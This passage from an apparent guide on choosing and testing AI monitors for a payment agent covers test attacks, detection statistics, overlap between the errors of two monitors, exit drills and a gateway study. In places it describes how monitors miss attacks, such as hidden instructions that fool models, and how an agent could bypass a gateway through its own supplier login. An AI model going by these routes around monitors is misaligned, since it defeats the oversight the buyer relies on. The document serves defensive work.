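Owning the gateway makes the monitor easy to test. The wholesaler can safely send the vendor a fraudulent test payment, because the gateway never passes it to the bank. The wholesaler should mix such tests into normal traffic so the vendor can't recognise them, and write new ones regularly so the vendor can't train its detector on them. It also needs harmless test payments to measure false alarms.

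A few tests can show that the monitor is connected, but they give only a rough estimate of how well it detects fraud. If it catches 18 of 20 test attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. Even 100 tests a month would often miss a decline from 90% to 85%, and they would not reveal that an attacker had exempted a single bank account from the checks.

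The choice of test attacks matters as much as the number. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that monitors do best on openly harmful requests, most of which the AI model would have refused anyway. The study used single English requests rather than agents at work, but a buyer can allow for the same problem when it scores a monitor. Suppose the wholesaler tries 100 attacks on its agent in a test environment and the agent ignores 70 of them. If the monitor catches those 70 and 20 of the other 30, it scores 90%. The wholesaler should instead track the monitor's score on the 30 attacks that would have worked, which is only two thirds.

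Writing and reviewing 100 realistic attacks takes days of skilled work. A company without that skill can pay a testing firm that doesn't sell monitors.

### Is a second monitor worth paying for?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If 80% of the actions that one misses also get past the other, together they miss

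0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

In the second case the buyer pays for two monitors and gets little more protection than from one.

If two vendors rent the same AI model, their monitors are likely to make the same mistakes, because a hidden instruction that fools the model may fool both products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' errors also overlap, especially among accurate models and those that share a developer or a basic design.

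Yang measured this overlap for agent actions. Two AI models from the same developer each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. They had 29 of these misses in common, so together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from other developers overlapped almost as much. Combining an AI model with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% and the model 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected with independent mistakes.

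The rules came from Yang's own earlier project, and no attacker was adapting to them. Mixing rules and models had a smaller advantage on another team's collection of risky commands. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud accounts. Still, the results suggest that the wholesaler's own payment rules will add more to the vendor's monitor than a second AI monitor would. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a study of payment approval, likewise found that monitors reading separate records add more than extra monitors reading the same record.

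A second monitor also adds false alarms. Suppose each one wrongly holds 3% of good payments.

| | Independent mistakes | 80% of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed, if either monitor can block | 1% | 8% |
| Good payments held, if either monitor can block | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Harmful actions missed, if both must agree to block | 19% | 12% |
| Good payments held, if both must agree to block | 0.09% | 2.4% |

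Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms when their mistakes are independent, but it lets through more fraud than either monitor would alone.

The wholesaler can estimate what a second monitor is worth. If it faces ten attempted frauds a month of $4,800 each, a single monitor that misses 10% lets through $4,800 a month on average. If either monitor can block, a second one whose mistakes are independent would prevent $4,320 of that and add about $580 in clerks' time, so it would be worth roughly $3,700 a month. If the monitors shared 80% of their mistakes, the second would be worth about $840. At a price of $20,000 a year, or $1,667 a month, it would pay for itself in the first case but not the second. At the overlap of about one half that Yang found, it would be worth about $2,100 and barely justify its price. These figures ignore the wholesaler's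 own rules, which would stop most of these frauds and leave fewer for either monitor to catch. A second vendor would also hold another copy of the wholesaler's data.

### Contract terms and exit drills

Some measures need the vendor's agreement. The wholesaler would want the vendor to report break-ins within a day and to give advance notice of a new AI model, subcontractor or owner. For audits, it would want the vendor to keep each old version of its detector for some months, so that an expert can replay a disputed payment. If the wholesaler leaves, it would want its rules and records in a format that another vendor can read, the vendor's copies deleted, and a few months of continued service. Banks can cite their regulators when they ask for such terms. The wholesaler has less bargaining power and may have to pay more or choose a vendor whose standard contract already includes these terms.

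An exit drill tests whether the wholesaler could leave its vendor. In the simplest version, the wholesaler disconnects the vendor for an hour, works from its own rules and counts the payments that pile up. In a fuller version, it sends copies of its questions to a competing vendor for a week without acting on the answers, then compares them with its current vendor's. The fuller version takes engineers' time and gives another company the data, and it still leaves out the slow parts of a real move, such as negotiating the contract.

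### The Open Process Control Plane

Waghmare and Sufi have also built software that lets a buyer change suppliers while keeping control of the rules. Their Open Process Control Plane sits between an agent and the outside services it uses, as the wholesaler's gateway does. The buyer's configuration sets what each supplier may see, who may authorise an action and which suppliers are eligible. To change suppliers, the buyer edits only the list of suppliers.

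Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested what happens when a supplier fails partway through an action. They ran 2,400 test episodes, combining 12 situations, most of them faults, with 50 variations and four ways of responding. In the hardest faults, the supplier carried out the action but its confirmation never arrived, arrived garbled or lacked the required evidence. Software that responded to every error by trying another supplier duplicated the action in all 150 of these cases, which for the wholesaler would mean paying an invoice twice.

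The Open Process Control Plane stopped instead, recorded that the outcome was unknown and named the supplier to check with. It also stopped in all 50 cases where the supplier had timed out before doing anything, even though trying another supplier would have been safe. Software cannot determine from a timeout alone whether the supplier has acted.

Crashes caused duplicates as well. In 60 tests, Waghmare and Sufi shut the software down during an action and restarted it. All 60 tests ended with a report of success, but 25 contained a duplicated action. Preventing duplicates required a permanent record on the buyer's side and a supplier that recognised repeated requests. The wholesaler's gateway should therefore save its log to disk and attach the same reference number to every attempt to pay an invoice. This protection fails if the agent requests the same payment under a new number.

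The wholesaler can safely let its gateway retry a monitoring vendor, or try a backup vendor, as often as it likes, because requesting a verdict doesn't move any money. It needs to be careful only when it retries the payment itself.

The tests used scripted requests and synthetic tool suppliers on one computer. They involved no AI agent, monitoring vendor or bank, so they don't show that the software makes agents safer or makes changing vendors cheaper. Waghmare and Sufi also built a cautious alternative from standard components, and it matched their product on every fault. The benefit therefore came from careful handling of uncertain outcomes, which a buyer can build into any gateway. The protection disappears if the agent can bypass the software with its own login to the supplier.

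In another of their tests, the software checked a record of a supplier change to see whether the new supplier had given the expected results. It accepted the record even though it contained no test cases, because none had failed. An exit drill could pass in the same way, so a buyer that asks its vendor or its own staff for proof of a successful drill should check what the drill tested.

### Could such a buyer run its own monitor?

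A company that can build a gateway, write attacks, compare detector versions and run exit drills might not need a vendor. This objection has some merit for the wholesaler's payments, because the approved list and the phone call would stop the invoice fraud without any AI. Together with the limits, they already form a simple monitor.

But the gateway is much easier to maintain than a detector. The wholesaler changes its rules when its business changes, perhaps a few times a year, while a detector needs work whenever attackers find a new method. Fixed rules also suit payments unusually well, because an account number is either on the list or not. A list can't show whether an agent's email to a customer gives away a confidential price, so a company whose agents do that kind of work may still want a vendor's detector behind its own gateway. A company with enough staff for every measure here,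 including monthly tests and a second monitor, probably has enough to run its own monitor.

A firm with 20 employees can't do most of this, but it can get much of the protection from its bank. Suppose it receives 200 invoices a month.

| Measure | Rough time per month |
|---|---|
| The agent prepares payments, and the owner releases them in the bank's app | 3.5 hours |
| Someone phones the supplier before the firm pays a new or changed account | 25 minutes |
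| Someone sends the agent a test invoice with a changed account number | 10 minutes |
| The owner practises cutting off the agent's access to the bank | A few minutes, twice a year |

The bank's app is then the enforcement point, and the bank statement is a record that neither the agent nor the vendor can alter. If releasing every payment takes too long, the owner can ask the bank for a separate login for the agent with low limits, such as $500 a payment and $2,000 a day. An owner who checks the account every morning would lose at most about $2,000 before noticing, even if the monitor approved every fraudulent payment. For agents that write code, Agent Security Index lists HOL Guard, which is free on one machine and pauses risky commands until the developer approves them.
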